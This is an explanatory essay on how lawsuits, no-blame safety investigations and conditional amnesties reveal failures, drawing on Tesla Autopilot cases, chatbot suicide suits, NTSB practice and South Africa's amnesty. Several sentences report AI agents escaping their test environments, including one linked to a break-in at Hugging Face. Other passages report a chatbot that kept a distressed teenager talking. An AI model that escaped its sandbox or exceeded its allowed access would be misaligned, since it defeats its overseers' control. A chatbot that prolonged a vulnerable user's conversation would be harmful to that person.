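The parties usually agree to a *protective order* early on. Each side can then label its own documents confidential, and a judge reviews the label only if someone objects. In one such order from a Tesla case, published by Counsel Stack (2025), the parties say they intend not to use the label "for tactical reasons". A stricter label, "attorneys' eyes only", lets the plaintiff's lawyers read a document but not the plaintiff. Tesla used that label in a suit over the death of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer whose car crashed on Autopilot in 2018.

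A settlement ends the parties' right to demand more evidence from each other, and it often obliges them to return or destroy the evidence they have received. Tesla settled with the Huang family in April 2024, just before the trial. It asked the court to keep the amount secret, calling confidentiality a "critical" term of the deal. The judge sealed ten exhibits the following month, according to a court record on Trellis (2024).

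Unsealing court records usually depends on an outsider. The court order in *Peter Velasco et al v. Chrysler Group LLC*, published by Justia, describes a typical sequence. A judge approved a protective order at the start of a suit over faulty power modules in cars, both sides filed documents under seal, and the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, asked to join the case to open them. The group lost at first, but in 2016 an appeals court ruled that a company needs compelling reasons to seal papers filed with a motion that concerns the substance of the case. The ruling doesn't help with documents that the lawyers exchanged but never filed, which the public generally has no right to see.

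### How the tobacco papers became public

The American tobacco lawsuits are the best evidence that discovery can produce a large public record. For four decades, cigarette companies beat or outlasted nearly every smoker who sued them. The first big break came from a leak rather than from discovery. In 1994 someone sent Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), several thousand pages that a paralegal had copied at a law firm working for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. The company went to court to get the papers back and failed, and the university put them online in 1995.

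Minnesota's attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, and the insurer Blue Cross sued the tobacco industry in August 1994 to recover what smoking had cost them. Their lawyers demanded the companies' internal indexes as well as the documents, so they would know what to ask for next. The companies claimed privilege over a vast number of documents. A court-appointed reviewer went through these by category and found evidence that lawyers had helped to conceal research on smoking and health. The judge ordered the companies to hand over about 39,000 of these documents, and in April 1998 the Supreme Court declined to intervene.

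The companies settled a month later for more than $6 billion. Minnesota also made them pay for public depositories that held tens of millions of pages, whereas a private plaintiff might have taken the money and returned the documents. That November, in a settlement with 46 other states, the industry also agreed to post documents online. UCSF gathered them into a searchable archive, which opened in 2002 and now has more than 14 million documents. One is a 1969 memo in which a Brown & Williamson executive wrote that "doubt is our product". In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, drew on this kind of evidence when she ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

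Minnesota had advantages that an ordinary plaintiff lacks. The state could pay for years of litigation, its attorney general answered to voters who might want the documents, and the companies had kept an enormous amount of paper. Disclosure also took a long time, and Brown & Williamson's memo was almost thirty years old when the archive's first depositories opened.

### Benavides v. Tesla

One of the fullest court records of an AI failure concerns a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay alert. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides Leon family, who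 then took Tesla to trial.

The plaintiffs most wanted the "collision snapshot", a record of what the car's cameras and software had detected. The car had sent it to Tesla's servers right after the crash and marked its own copy for deletion, as Thadani and Siddiqui recount in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*. Two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service center, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it did not have the snapshot.

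In 2024 the plaintiffs got the computers back from the Florida Highway Patrol and hired a hacker known as greentheonly. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it held. The hacker objected that this could overwrite the evidence, and the two sides eventually agreed that he could work from a copy. Within minutes he found the key data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla then acknowledged that the snapshot had been on its servers all along.

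Both sides told the jury that the recovered data supported their case. The data showed that the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, but still planned a path straight through the spot where the couple stood. At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in just under two seconds. The plaintiffs argued that the data proved the system had detected the danger and failed to warn McGee. Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have had time to react.

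Discovery did not settle why the data had gone missing. A Tesla engineer could not explain it at the trial, according to Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, and the company's lawyer called its handling of the data "clumsy". Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered the company to repay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering it. Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site very critical of Tesla, reports in *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* that she sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" violations.

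In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla's share of the about $129 million in compensation was roughly $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which has filed a brief supporting Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

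Much of this evidence is public because Angulo and the Benavides Leon family turned down what they called "a lot of money" for a confidential settlement. The snapshot might never have come out if they had accepted, or if the police had not kept the computers for five years.

### The chatbot cases

Lawsuits over chatbots have revealed much less about what went on inside the companies. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI chatbot app, along with its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had killed himself after months of intimate conversations with one of the app's characters. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge let most of her claims go ahead and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. That ruling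 matters to later plaintiffs, but in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The best-known evidence, the boy's chats, had come from his family. Because of the settlement, no jury in this case will hear about any internal documents the companies may have handed over.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam killed himself. They had found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone, so they too had their main evidence before discovery began. They accuse the company of designing a product that drew him away from his family and kept him talking after its systems detected he was at risk. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that the full history showed it had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame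 in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

So the two sides were quoting the same conversations to support opposing arguments, and the public could not read them. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that it had filed the transcripts under seal because they were sensitive. Three weeks later it added that the family wanted to keep only selected portions sealed. Defendants can also use discovery to demand information from plaintiffs. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI's lawyers had asked the Raines for a list of everyone at Adam's memorial service, and for any photographs and eulogies.

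The case then slowed down. In February 2026 a California judge joined it with eleven others, over the Raines' opposition. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) paused all twelve cases and barred motions to force discovery until a new judge took over. Coordination can keep the same lawyers from requesting the same terabytes of data a dozen times, but it also made the first family to sue wait for the rest. By December 2026 there were 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and the parties were still arguing about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI calls it a service, which would take it outside strict product liability.

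### Twenty million conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. The dispute over ChatGPT's logs in that case shows how far discovery can reach and how little the public may gain from it. The newspaper wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would normally delete, including chats that users had asked it to erase. OpenAI objected that this broke its promises to people who had nothing to do with the case. The obligation to keep new logs ended that September.

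The parties then argued about a sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI had offered to produce them with identifying details removed, but later proposed to search them itself and hand over only those related to the plaintiffs' work. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and in January 2026 the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her order. He accepted that users had a privacy interest, but thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the protective order were enough to protect it.

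A random sample of that size could answer questions about more than copyright. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in every 50,000 conversations, 20 million of them should contain about 400 examples. That would be enough to estimate the rate well, which a trial over one death could not do. But the protective order limits who can see the logs, and the lawyers have them for a copyright case about newspaper articles.

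### What lawsuits leave uninvestigated

A court learns about a failure only if somebody sues over it. An applicant rejected by a hiring model may never find out why, and a near miss leaves nobody with a loss to claim. Hugging Face suffered a loss but chose not to sue. Even a family with a strong claim needs a lawyer who will take it. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese engineer whose 15-year-old son died in April 2026, spent three months without information from investigators in his own country before he found American lawyers, who have now sued OpenAI for him. Other disputes go to private arbitration. Marc Dobin, a Tesla owner, used it to win back the $10,600 he had paid for Full Self-Driving, as Thadani and Siddiqui report, but an arbitrator's ruling does not usually give anyone else access to a company's files.

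State attorneys general can fill some of these gaps because they do not need an injured client. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Iowa's suit includes a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). However, the main charge in these suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, so the states' lawyers have more reason to investigate what the company told parents and customers than why an agent broke out of its test environment.

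Private lawyers have the same bias, because their clients win by proving fault. The Raines' lawyer told Fortune (2025) that the case would put on trial whether OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had rushed out a dangerous version of ChatGPT to win the AI race. That question is important, but an engineer trying to prevent the next death would also ask which part of the training made the model so agreeable, and whether the safeguards weaken in long conversations. Lawyers may pursue these questions if the answers help prove a defect, but will otherwise use their limited deposition time for other questions.

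In the Benavides case, the judge kept the jury from hearing the National Transportation Safety Board's opinions and its finding of probable cause in an earlier Tesla crash. She let in evidence of other crashes to show what Tesla knew, but told jurors not to infer that a defect had caused those crashes. Such rulings protect a defendant from prejudice, but they also prevent a jury from looking for a pattern. Jurors also do not give reasons, so nobody outside the jury room knows how they arrived at 33 percent as Tesla's share of the fault, or which change to Autopilot would have made it zero. Judges at the ICTY, by contrast, had to explain their verdicts in writing, often over hundreds of pages.

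Settlement is probably the biggest obstacle, because companies often most want to settle the cases that would reveal the most. Suppose a plaintiff would receive $100 million for winning, both sides put the chance at 50 percent, and each would spend $5 million on the trial. The plaintiff expects to end up with $45 million (0.5 × 100 − 5) and the defendant expects to lose $55 million (0.5 × 100 + 5), so any settlement between those amounts leaves both better off. Now suppose the trial would also make public documents that would cost the defendant another $60 million in other lawsuits. The defendant would then pay up to $115 million to avoid the trial, while the plaintiff would still accept anything above $45 million.

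Companies do not always make this calculation well. Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the Benavides trial, according to Electrek (2026). IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology site, reported in September that Tesla had been settling more cases since that verdict, including a confidential deal over the death of Genesis Mendoza Martinez, whose car had hit a fire truck with Autopilot on. The judge in that case had already allowed a claim that Tesla misled buyers about Autopilot to go forward. Electrek argued that the company was paying to keep the evidence out of a public trial. Electrek inferred that motive, and defendants also settle to save costs or to avoid an unpredictable jury, but a settlement keeps the evidence out of a public trial whatever the reason for it.

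A bereaved family can hardly be blamed for accepting a settlement. The public has a real interest in the documents, but to get them released the family would have to go through years of litigation and risk getting nothing. A state attorney general is in a better position to hold out. Minnesota gave up some bargaining power by demanding a public archive, but the demand made the documents available to everyone. The states now suing OpenAI could ask for the same.

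## The case for protecting people who disclose: no-blame safety investigation

A public archive can contain only what people at a company wrote down, and employees who expect a lawsuit may write down less. Safety investigators will give up some punishment to get an explanation from the people closest to a failure.

On 1 December 1974, a TWA jet descending toward Dulles airport, outside Washington, flew into a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. The crew thought their clearance let them descend before they had passed the high ground. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's.

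Supporters of no-blame investigation argue from accidents like this one. Most failures have several causes, and punishing the United crew would not have fixed a confusing chart or the controllers' phrasing. The people who know a chart is confusing are often those who have misread it, and they have little reason to say so if they could lose their licenses for it. A near miss leaves no wreckage for investigators to examine, and the crew may be the only people who know that anything went wrong.

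### Confidential reports to NASA

In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, promised leniency to people who reported safety problems. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so the following year NASA, which had no power over them, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

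The reporter's name goes on a strip at the top of the form. NASA's analysts may contact the reporter for more detail. They then return the strip and remove anything else that could identify the person before adding the report to a public database. The FAA's rules bar it from using these reports to punish anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes.

If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, such as from radar, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can still avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may put the violation on the pilot's record. This waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent, didn't involve an accident or a crime, and didn't show that the pilot was unfit to fly. The FAA must also not have found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't bind an employer or someone who sues.

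The waiver therefore does not help a pilot who has just crashed, and NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. An OpenAI engineer could have used a similar system in May 2026 to report that models were escaping their test environment, but it would not have protected the engineer's account of the July break-in.

### Where error ends and recklessness begins

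Safety researchers use the term *just culture* for a workplace where people can report honest mistakes without punishment but still have to answer for reckless acts, such as flying a plane drunk. The British psychologist James Reason set out the idea in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). He was best known for comparing an organization's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it. An accident happens when the holes line up, and managers or designers may have made most of them years before the person at the controls made a mistake.

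James Reason suggested several questions for deciding whether someone deserves blame. Did they intend the harm? Were they under the influence of alcohol or drugs? Did they knowingly break a safety rule, and was the rule clear and workable? Someone who knowingly breaks a workable rule may be reckless, but if nobody can do the job without breaking the rule, the organization is at fault. In Reason's *substitution test*, investigators ask whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, blaming the individual achieves little.

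The substitution test can excuse too much when a whole industry has bad habits. If managers at other AI companies would also have continued testing after the escapes in May, OpenAI's managers would pass the test, even if doing so was dangerous.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has also flown airliners, doubts that there is a clear line between error and recklessness. In *Just Culture* (2007), he argued that people draw the line once they know how badly things turned out, so what matters is who gets to draw it. He described a Swedish nurse who was convicted after volunteering that she might have prepared the wrong dose for a baby who died. Her colleagues could reasonably have concluded that they should keep quiet about their own mistakes. In later editions, Dekker also asked who had been hurt, what they needed and who was obliged to provide it, which gives victims a role that a purely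 technical inquiry does not.

### What the law protects

The international rules for investigating air accidents are in an annex to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 civil aviation treaty. Countries adopted the annex in 1951 but added the rule separating investigations from blame proceedings only in 1994. The current edition, *Annex 13* (2024) from the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), gives investigations the "sole objective" of preventing accidents and incidents. It defines causes as the acts, omissions, events or conditions that led to an accident, and specifies that identifying them does not imply fault.

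Annex 13 also covers near misses. States must investigate serious incidents involving all but the smallest aircraft, because the difference between an accident and a serious incident "lies only in the result". Witness statements and cockpit recordings get special protection. A state may release them for purposes other than the investigation only if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely damage to this investigation and future ones, so a witness can't be certain that a statement will stay private. States can also depart from the annex if they notify ICAO.

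American law gives witnesses less protection than its reputation suggests. Title 49 of the U.S. Code bars the use of any part of a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report in a suit for damages over a matter the report mentions. The provision does not mention criminal trials. It also excludes *factual reports*, in which the board's investigators record their findings, such as the readings from a flight recorder. A jury in such a suit may therefore see a factual report, but not the board's final report, which adds analysis, a probable cause and recommendations.

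Board employees can testify by deposition about what they saw, but they may not give opinions or appear in court in a damages suit. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Testimony of Board Employees* (2014) gives reasons that include keeping the board impartial and preventing it from having too much influence on lawsuits, but it does not list encouraging witnesses to talk as a reason.

Lawyers still argue about which parts of an investigation report count as facts that can be used in court. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which one side argued that factual information from an investigation was admissible, but the court struck out the board's report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it. The rule is useful to companies too. After a United jet crashed at Sioux City in 1989, the plaintiffs wanted to use the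 board's report to support their claims, including one for punitive damages. United and the engine maker, General Electric, asked the judge to exclude it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa* (1991).

A witness's own words are less protected than the board's conclusions. The board often publishes interview transcripts, which a plaintiff's lawyer can read. Anyone may object to the release of a transcript, but under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) the board decides. The board can also subpoena testimony, and someone who knowingly conceals part of a crashed aircraft faces up to ten years in prison. Witnesses in an American no-blame investigation can be confident that the investigator isn't building a case against them, but other people may still use what they say.

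Investigators can do more to reassure people who disclose. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later found that four bolts had been missing when the plane was delivered, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The board had asked Boeing for the names of factory workers who might know why. But its chair, Jennifer Homendy, then told senators that so much attention to individual workers' names might discourage them from coming forward, and she instructed her staff to protect their identities. When Alabama's attorney general asked OpenAI for names, it was as a law enforcer who could use them to build a case.

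### Companies inside the investigation

The NTSB cannot employ an expert on every engine and autopilot, so it uses a *party system*. The lead investigator invites organizations whose staff or products were involved in the accident to send technical specialists. After a plane crash, the specialists might come from the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union. The FAA is entitled to take part in aviation cases, but everyone else needs an invitation.

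The specialists join groups led by NTSB staff, each covering a subject such as engines or human performance. They examine the evidence together and sign the group's notes, adding any objections. They can later propose findings, but only the board's staff do the analysis. The NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative* excludes lawyers, insurers and anyone representing claimants, and it forbids parties to withhold relevant information. If a company reviews its own procedures because of the accident, it must give the board the results.

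This arrangement quickly gets information to people who can act on it. A manufacturer that helps find a cracked part can warn airlines before the report comes out, if the lead investigator agrees.

It also gives a company with a great deal at stake an early view of the evidence and a chance to influence which facts the group pursues. Families do not get the same chance. *The Impact of NTSB Reports in Civil Litigation*, which a lawyer wrote for the American pilots' association AOPA, complains that pilots and their representatives rarely become parties, while manufacturers routinely comment on the final report. The board's main sanction is to remove a party, which a company may not mind much. In 2018 the board removed Tesla from the investigation of Walter Huang's death for publishing information about the crash too early, though Tesla said it had already decided to leave.

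### The death of Elaine Herzberg

The NTSB has already used this method on an AI failure. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Both the NTSB and prosecutors investigated, so the case shows what each kind of inquiry leaves out.

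The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 300 feet away. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it failed to predict her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. It was designed not to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe, so it relied on Vasquez to intervene. Vasquez had been looking down toward her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

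The board then looked at why so much depended on one person. Uber had switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking during self-driving tests, without fully replacing them. It had also cut the operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but the company rarely checked the footage. The investigators called Vasquez's long distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

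Prosecutors had the narrower task of deciding whether to bring criminal charges. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, who had taken over the case because the local office had a conflict of interest, found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

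| Subject | NTSB's findings | Result of the criminal process |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Her phone distracted her throughout the trip; an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe | Guilty plea to endangerment and three years' probation |
| Uber's software | It never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian or predicted her path | No finding |
| Braking | Switching off Volvo's systems removed a layer of safety | No finding |
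| Uber's management | An inadequate safety culture contributed to the crash | No basis for criminal liability |
| Herzberg | She crossed outside a crosswalk, possibly with her judgment impaired by drugs | No finding |
| Arizona | The state's oversight of testing was insufficient | No finding |
| Prevention | Six recommendations to Uber, Arizona, the federal road-safety regulator and an association of state vehicle officials | None |

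The NTSB's account is far more useful for preventing another death. Someone who read only the prosecution's outcome would think the crash had one cause. Yet the board, too, named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's failures as contributing factors. Visual Expert, a human-factors website, objected that this "points the finger" at her despite the board's own evidence about the company. Readers are likely to interpret "probable cause" as blame, regardless of the NTSB's rules.

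The case also casts doubt on the idea that people will talk freely to a no-blame investigator. Vasquez told the NTSB that she had been monitoring the self-driving system and had not used either of her phones before the crash. Phone records contradicted her. The police were investigating her at the same time, so she had good reason to be careful, and the NTSB could not have promised that a prosecutor would never see her answers. Her lawyers later argued that she had only been listening to the show while she checked work messages on another phone. She took a plea deal, so no jury decided whether that was true.

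Neither process compensated Herzberg's family, who settled with Uber soon after the crash, according to FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*. Uber changed its testing by putting a second operator back in the car, monitoring operators' attention in real time and making Volvo's braking available again. In August 2020 it promised to publish more safety information, as Laing (2020) reported in *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*.

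### Fifty recommendations

The board could not make Uber do any of this, and it cannot make the government follow its recommendations either. The Secretary of Transportation must reply to them within 90 days but can refuse them by giving reasons.

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. In March 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) made urgent recommendations about the airspace, and the Transportation Secretary acted on them at once. The full investigation took a year. It produced 74 findings, 50 recommendations and more than 19,000 pages of public evidence, according to the NTSB (2026). (NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy has since given the number of findings as 75.) As the investigation ended, Homendy blamed inaction by government agencies and other systemic failures, according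 to Bloomberg Law's *‘Systemic’ Flaws Led to Fatal 2025 Midair Crash Near Washington* (2026).

The most disputed recommendation concerned ADS-B, a system that lets aircraft broadcast their positions. Most aircraft near busy airports must carry the transmitter, ADS-B Out, but not the receiver, ADS-B In, which shows pilots nearby aircraft. The board's simulation indicated that a receiver with alerts would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and again 35 seconds before it.

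In February 2026, the board told House committee leaders that it could not support their safety bill, the ALERT Act, partly because the bill did not require the receivers. It also published a side-by-side comparison of the bill with its own recommendations. The committees rewrote the bill, and in March the board accepted that the new text would address those recommendations (*Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board*, 2026). But the House and Senate passed competing bills and spent months negotiating. In July, Homendy complained that the country was "no closer" to fixing many of the gaps (*Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, 2026).

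Negotiators announced a final deal on 7 December, before Congress had voted on it. The deal would require the receivers by 2031, according to *Congressional leaders reach bipartisan safety deal following deadly 2025 DCA plane crash* (Blair, 2026). *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) adds that routine military flights would lose their exemption from broadcasting their positions. Victims' families had made repeated trips to the Capitol to press for the deal, according to *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (ABC News, 2026).

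If the deal passes, the deadline will fall about six years after the collision. The board's work still mattered, because it gave the families and legislators a specific list to measure each bill against. But the board has built its credibility over almost sixty years, and Congress and the FAA could turn its advice into law. An investigator of AI failures would start with no such reputation and might have no regulator to advise.

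### Copying the model for AI

In April 2026, StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* described a plan to bring this approach to Utah. Michelle Sipics, a fellow at the Aspen Policy Academy, wrote the plan for the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office runs a *regulatory sandbox*, in which companies can get exemptions from some rules while regulators monitor their products. Under the plan, officials, developers and industry experts would investigate failures together, looking for root causes rather than someone to penalize. Companies in the sandbox would pledge to publish the findings.

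The sandbox gives Utah something to offer in return for disclosure, but under the plan a company that stays out of it would not have to disclose anything to the state. According to StateScoop, the plan also covers only cases in which generative AI causes direct harm. That would leave out near misses, which are the main strength of NASA's system. Legislators in other states were thinking more about liability. Colorado's were still debating how to divide responsibility between the companies that develop AI systems and those that deploy them.

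Sipics argued that aviation became safer partly because the industry used what it learned from investigations to improve training, design and maintenance. The comparison with AI holds well in one respect, because thousands of aircraft can share a faulty part and millions of people can use the same model. One good investigation may therefore prevent many failures. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, also favors having people report AI incidents to an independent outside body.

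The comparison is much weaker for what an investigator can offer a witness. The FAA licenses pilots and can penalize them, so it can offer to waive a penalty. AI engineers need no license and are more likely to fear being fired or sued. To protect them, legislators would have to restrict what employers and plaintiffs can do, which is a much bigger step than an agency promising not to impose its own penalties.

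Flying is also a single activity with a clear beginning and end, while AI systems drive cars, screen job applicants and write software. Even in aviation, the international rules cover only what governments already license. Annex 13 has applied to remotely piloted aircraft since 26 November 2026, but only if an authority has certified the aircraft or authorized the operator. An AI board would have to decide which failures to investigate and would need different experts for a biased hiring model than for an escaped agent.

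An agent's escape might not count as an accident. Under Annex 13, investigators who suspect sabotage or another unlawful act must alert the security authorities, and the NTSB can lose its priority over other federal agencies when a crime is suspected. The Hugging Face break-in looked like a crime from the start, and the company went to the FBI, so a no-blame investigator might have had to give way to the criminal investigation.

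Legislators could copy the NTSB's party system more easily, since few people outside the large developers understand their models. OpenAI could redact its outside investigators' report, but under the NTSB's rules, the board would decide what to release and the company would need permission to comment.

The board's reports don't award compensation, and keeping its conclusions out of court would probably hurt victims of AI failures more than it hurts victims of plane crashes. After a crash, a family's lawyer can hire an engineer to study the factual report and, later, the wreckage, but a family suing over a chatbot can't hire an expert to examine a model that only the developer can run. If legislators barred an AI board's conclusions from damages suits, they could still require the board to publish the logs and test results behind those conclusions and to let the family's expert run the same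 tests on the model.

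## The case for trading leniency for truth: South Africa, Colombia and Northern Ireland

A conditional amnesty would have given Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the fatal Uber crash, a reason to be honest with the NTSB, since only a full account would have saved her from prosecution. Supporters of such amnesties think a state can bargain with its power to punish. They accept that some guilty people will escape punishment, because without an amnesty many would escape it anyway for lack of evidence, and nobody would learn what they had done.

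South Africa made the best-known attempt. Its apartheid government and the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, agreed on an amnesty in late 1993, at the end of their negotiations over a new constitution. Jenkins (2007), in *'They have built a legal system without punishment'*, explains that each person had to apply for amnesty and meet conditions set by law. Earlier amnesties elsewhere had often covered whole groups without any inquiry into what individual members had done. Archbishop Desmond Tutu, who chaired the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, argued that South Africa's approach encouraged accountability, because applicants had to admit their crimes.

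### From application to amnesty

Parliament gave the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's Amnesty Committee the power to grant amnesty. According to the commission's *Report of the Amnesty Committee*, only individuals could apply, under oath and for specific acts. The acts had to fall between March 1960, the month of the Sharpeville massacre, and 10 May 1994, when Nelson Mandela became president. The committee refused to consider applications that arrived after 30 September 1997.

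It then asked whether the act had a political objective, considering the applicant's motive, the gravity of the act, its target, any orders from superiors, and whether the violence was proportionate to its aim. Applicants who had acted out of spite did not qualify, nor did those who had acted for personal gain, with an exception for paid informers.

An applicant also had to make full disclosure, which meant giving a truthful account of the planning, the act and any cover-up, including other people's roles. A lie about anything important led to refusal. But this duty covered only the incident in the application. A policeman who had taken part in four murders could confess to the one he expected detectives to solve and keep quiet about the other three. The committee thought the law required this limit, but accepted that criticism of it was "serious and substantial".

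If the act was a killing, abduction, torture or severe ill-treatment, a panel led by a judge held a public hearing, near the scene of the crime where possible. Victims could testify and oppose the application, and the panel could let the victims' lawyers cross-examine the applicant.

Amnesty ended all criminal and civil liability for the act. Prisoners who received it went free, and the state erased their convictions. A person whose application failed could still face trial, but prosecutors could not use the application, or any evidence it led to, against that person.

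The rules were also unfair to applicants who had been wrongly convicted. With no crime to confess, they stayed in prison while guilty co-applicants were released. The committee could only recommend that the president look at such cases.

The committee counted 7,115 applications. The United States Institute of Peace reports 849 grants and 5,392 refusals, while the Peace Accords Matrix lists 913 and 5,457 by March 2001, when a few cases were still open. On either count, about one in seven decided applications succeeded. This rate makes the committee look stricter than it was. Roughly 65 percent of applications came from people in custody, and the committee rejected many of those without a hearing because they concerned ordinary crimes.

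### The families' objection

The first amnesty hearing took place in May 1996. Ten days later, the Azanian Peoples Organisation and relatives of murdered activists, including Steve Biko's widow, asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the amnesty. They wanted the killers prosecuted. They also wanted compensation from the killers and from the state that had employed them, and argued that Parliament had no right to take these claims away.

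In *Azanian Peoples Organisation (AZAPO) and others v. President of the Republic* (1996), Ismail Mahomed, deputy president of the Constitutional Court of South Africa, acknowledged that an amnesty "effectively obliterates" a victim's right to redress. He upheld the amnesty because the interim constitution had authorized it, and he gave two practical reasons why the drafters might have done so. First, the security forces had worked in secret and many witnesses were dead or unwilling to talk, so the right to prosecute often existed only in theory. The offenders had the missing facts and would not give them up without an incentive. Second, without an amnesty, the people who stood to lose from democracy might never have agreed to it. Jenkins interviewed three of the four main negotiators of the amnesty and found the second claim very hard to test.

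Mahomed applied the same logic to claims for damages against the offender, since an offender who could lose his house by confessing also has a reason to keep quiet. The families' lawyer asked why the state should be immune too, since a policeman with a personal amnesty would hardly stay silent to save the government money. Mahomed called this a serious objection and conceded that it was right in many cases, although officials still in their jobs might feel pressure to protect their superiors. He defended the state's immunity mainly on the grounds that South Africa was short of money, and Parliament could choose to spend what it had on schools, housing, health care and reparations suited to each family, instead of on full damages for those who were able to sue.

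Successful applicants got amnesty at once, while victims had to wait for Parliament to decide on reparations. Families also disputed whether applicants had told the whole truth. In 2000 the committee granted amnesty to Craig Williamson and Roger Raven for letter bombs that killed the activists Ruth First and Jeanette Schoon, and Schoon's six-year-old daughter, Katryn. The families asked the High Court to overturn the decision, arguing among other things that the men had held back facts about whom they targeted and who else was involved.

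### Who came forward

The offer of amnesty appealed mainly to people who expected to be caught. In October 1996 a court sentenced Eugene de Kock, who had run a police death squad from a farm called Vlakplaas, to two life terms plus 212 years. De Kock had applied for amnesty, and his accomplices followed. According to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *TRC Final Report*, 48 percent of applicants from the Security Branch, the political police, were involved in incidents linked to him. The commission had "no doubt" that it would have received far fewer applications without his prosecution. It saw smaller surges after prosecutors opened investigations in other provinces.

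The deadline probably caused some of the rush. In 1997 the Los Angeles Times' *Deadline in S. Africa Spurs Amnesty Pleas* described ANC officials delivering a large cardboard box full of applications. But the deadline applied to everyone, so it does not explain why so many of the policemen who applied had worked with De Kock.

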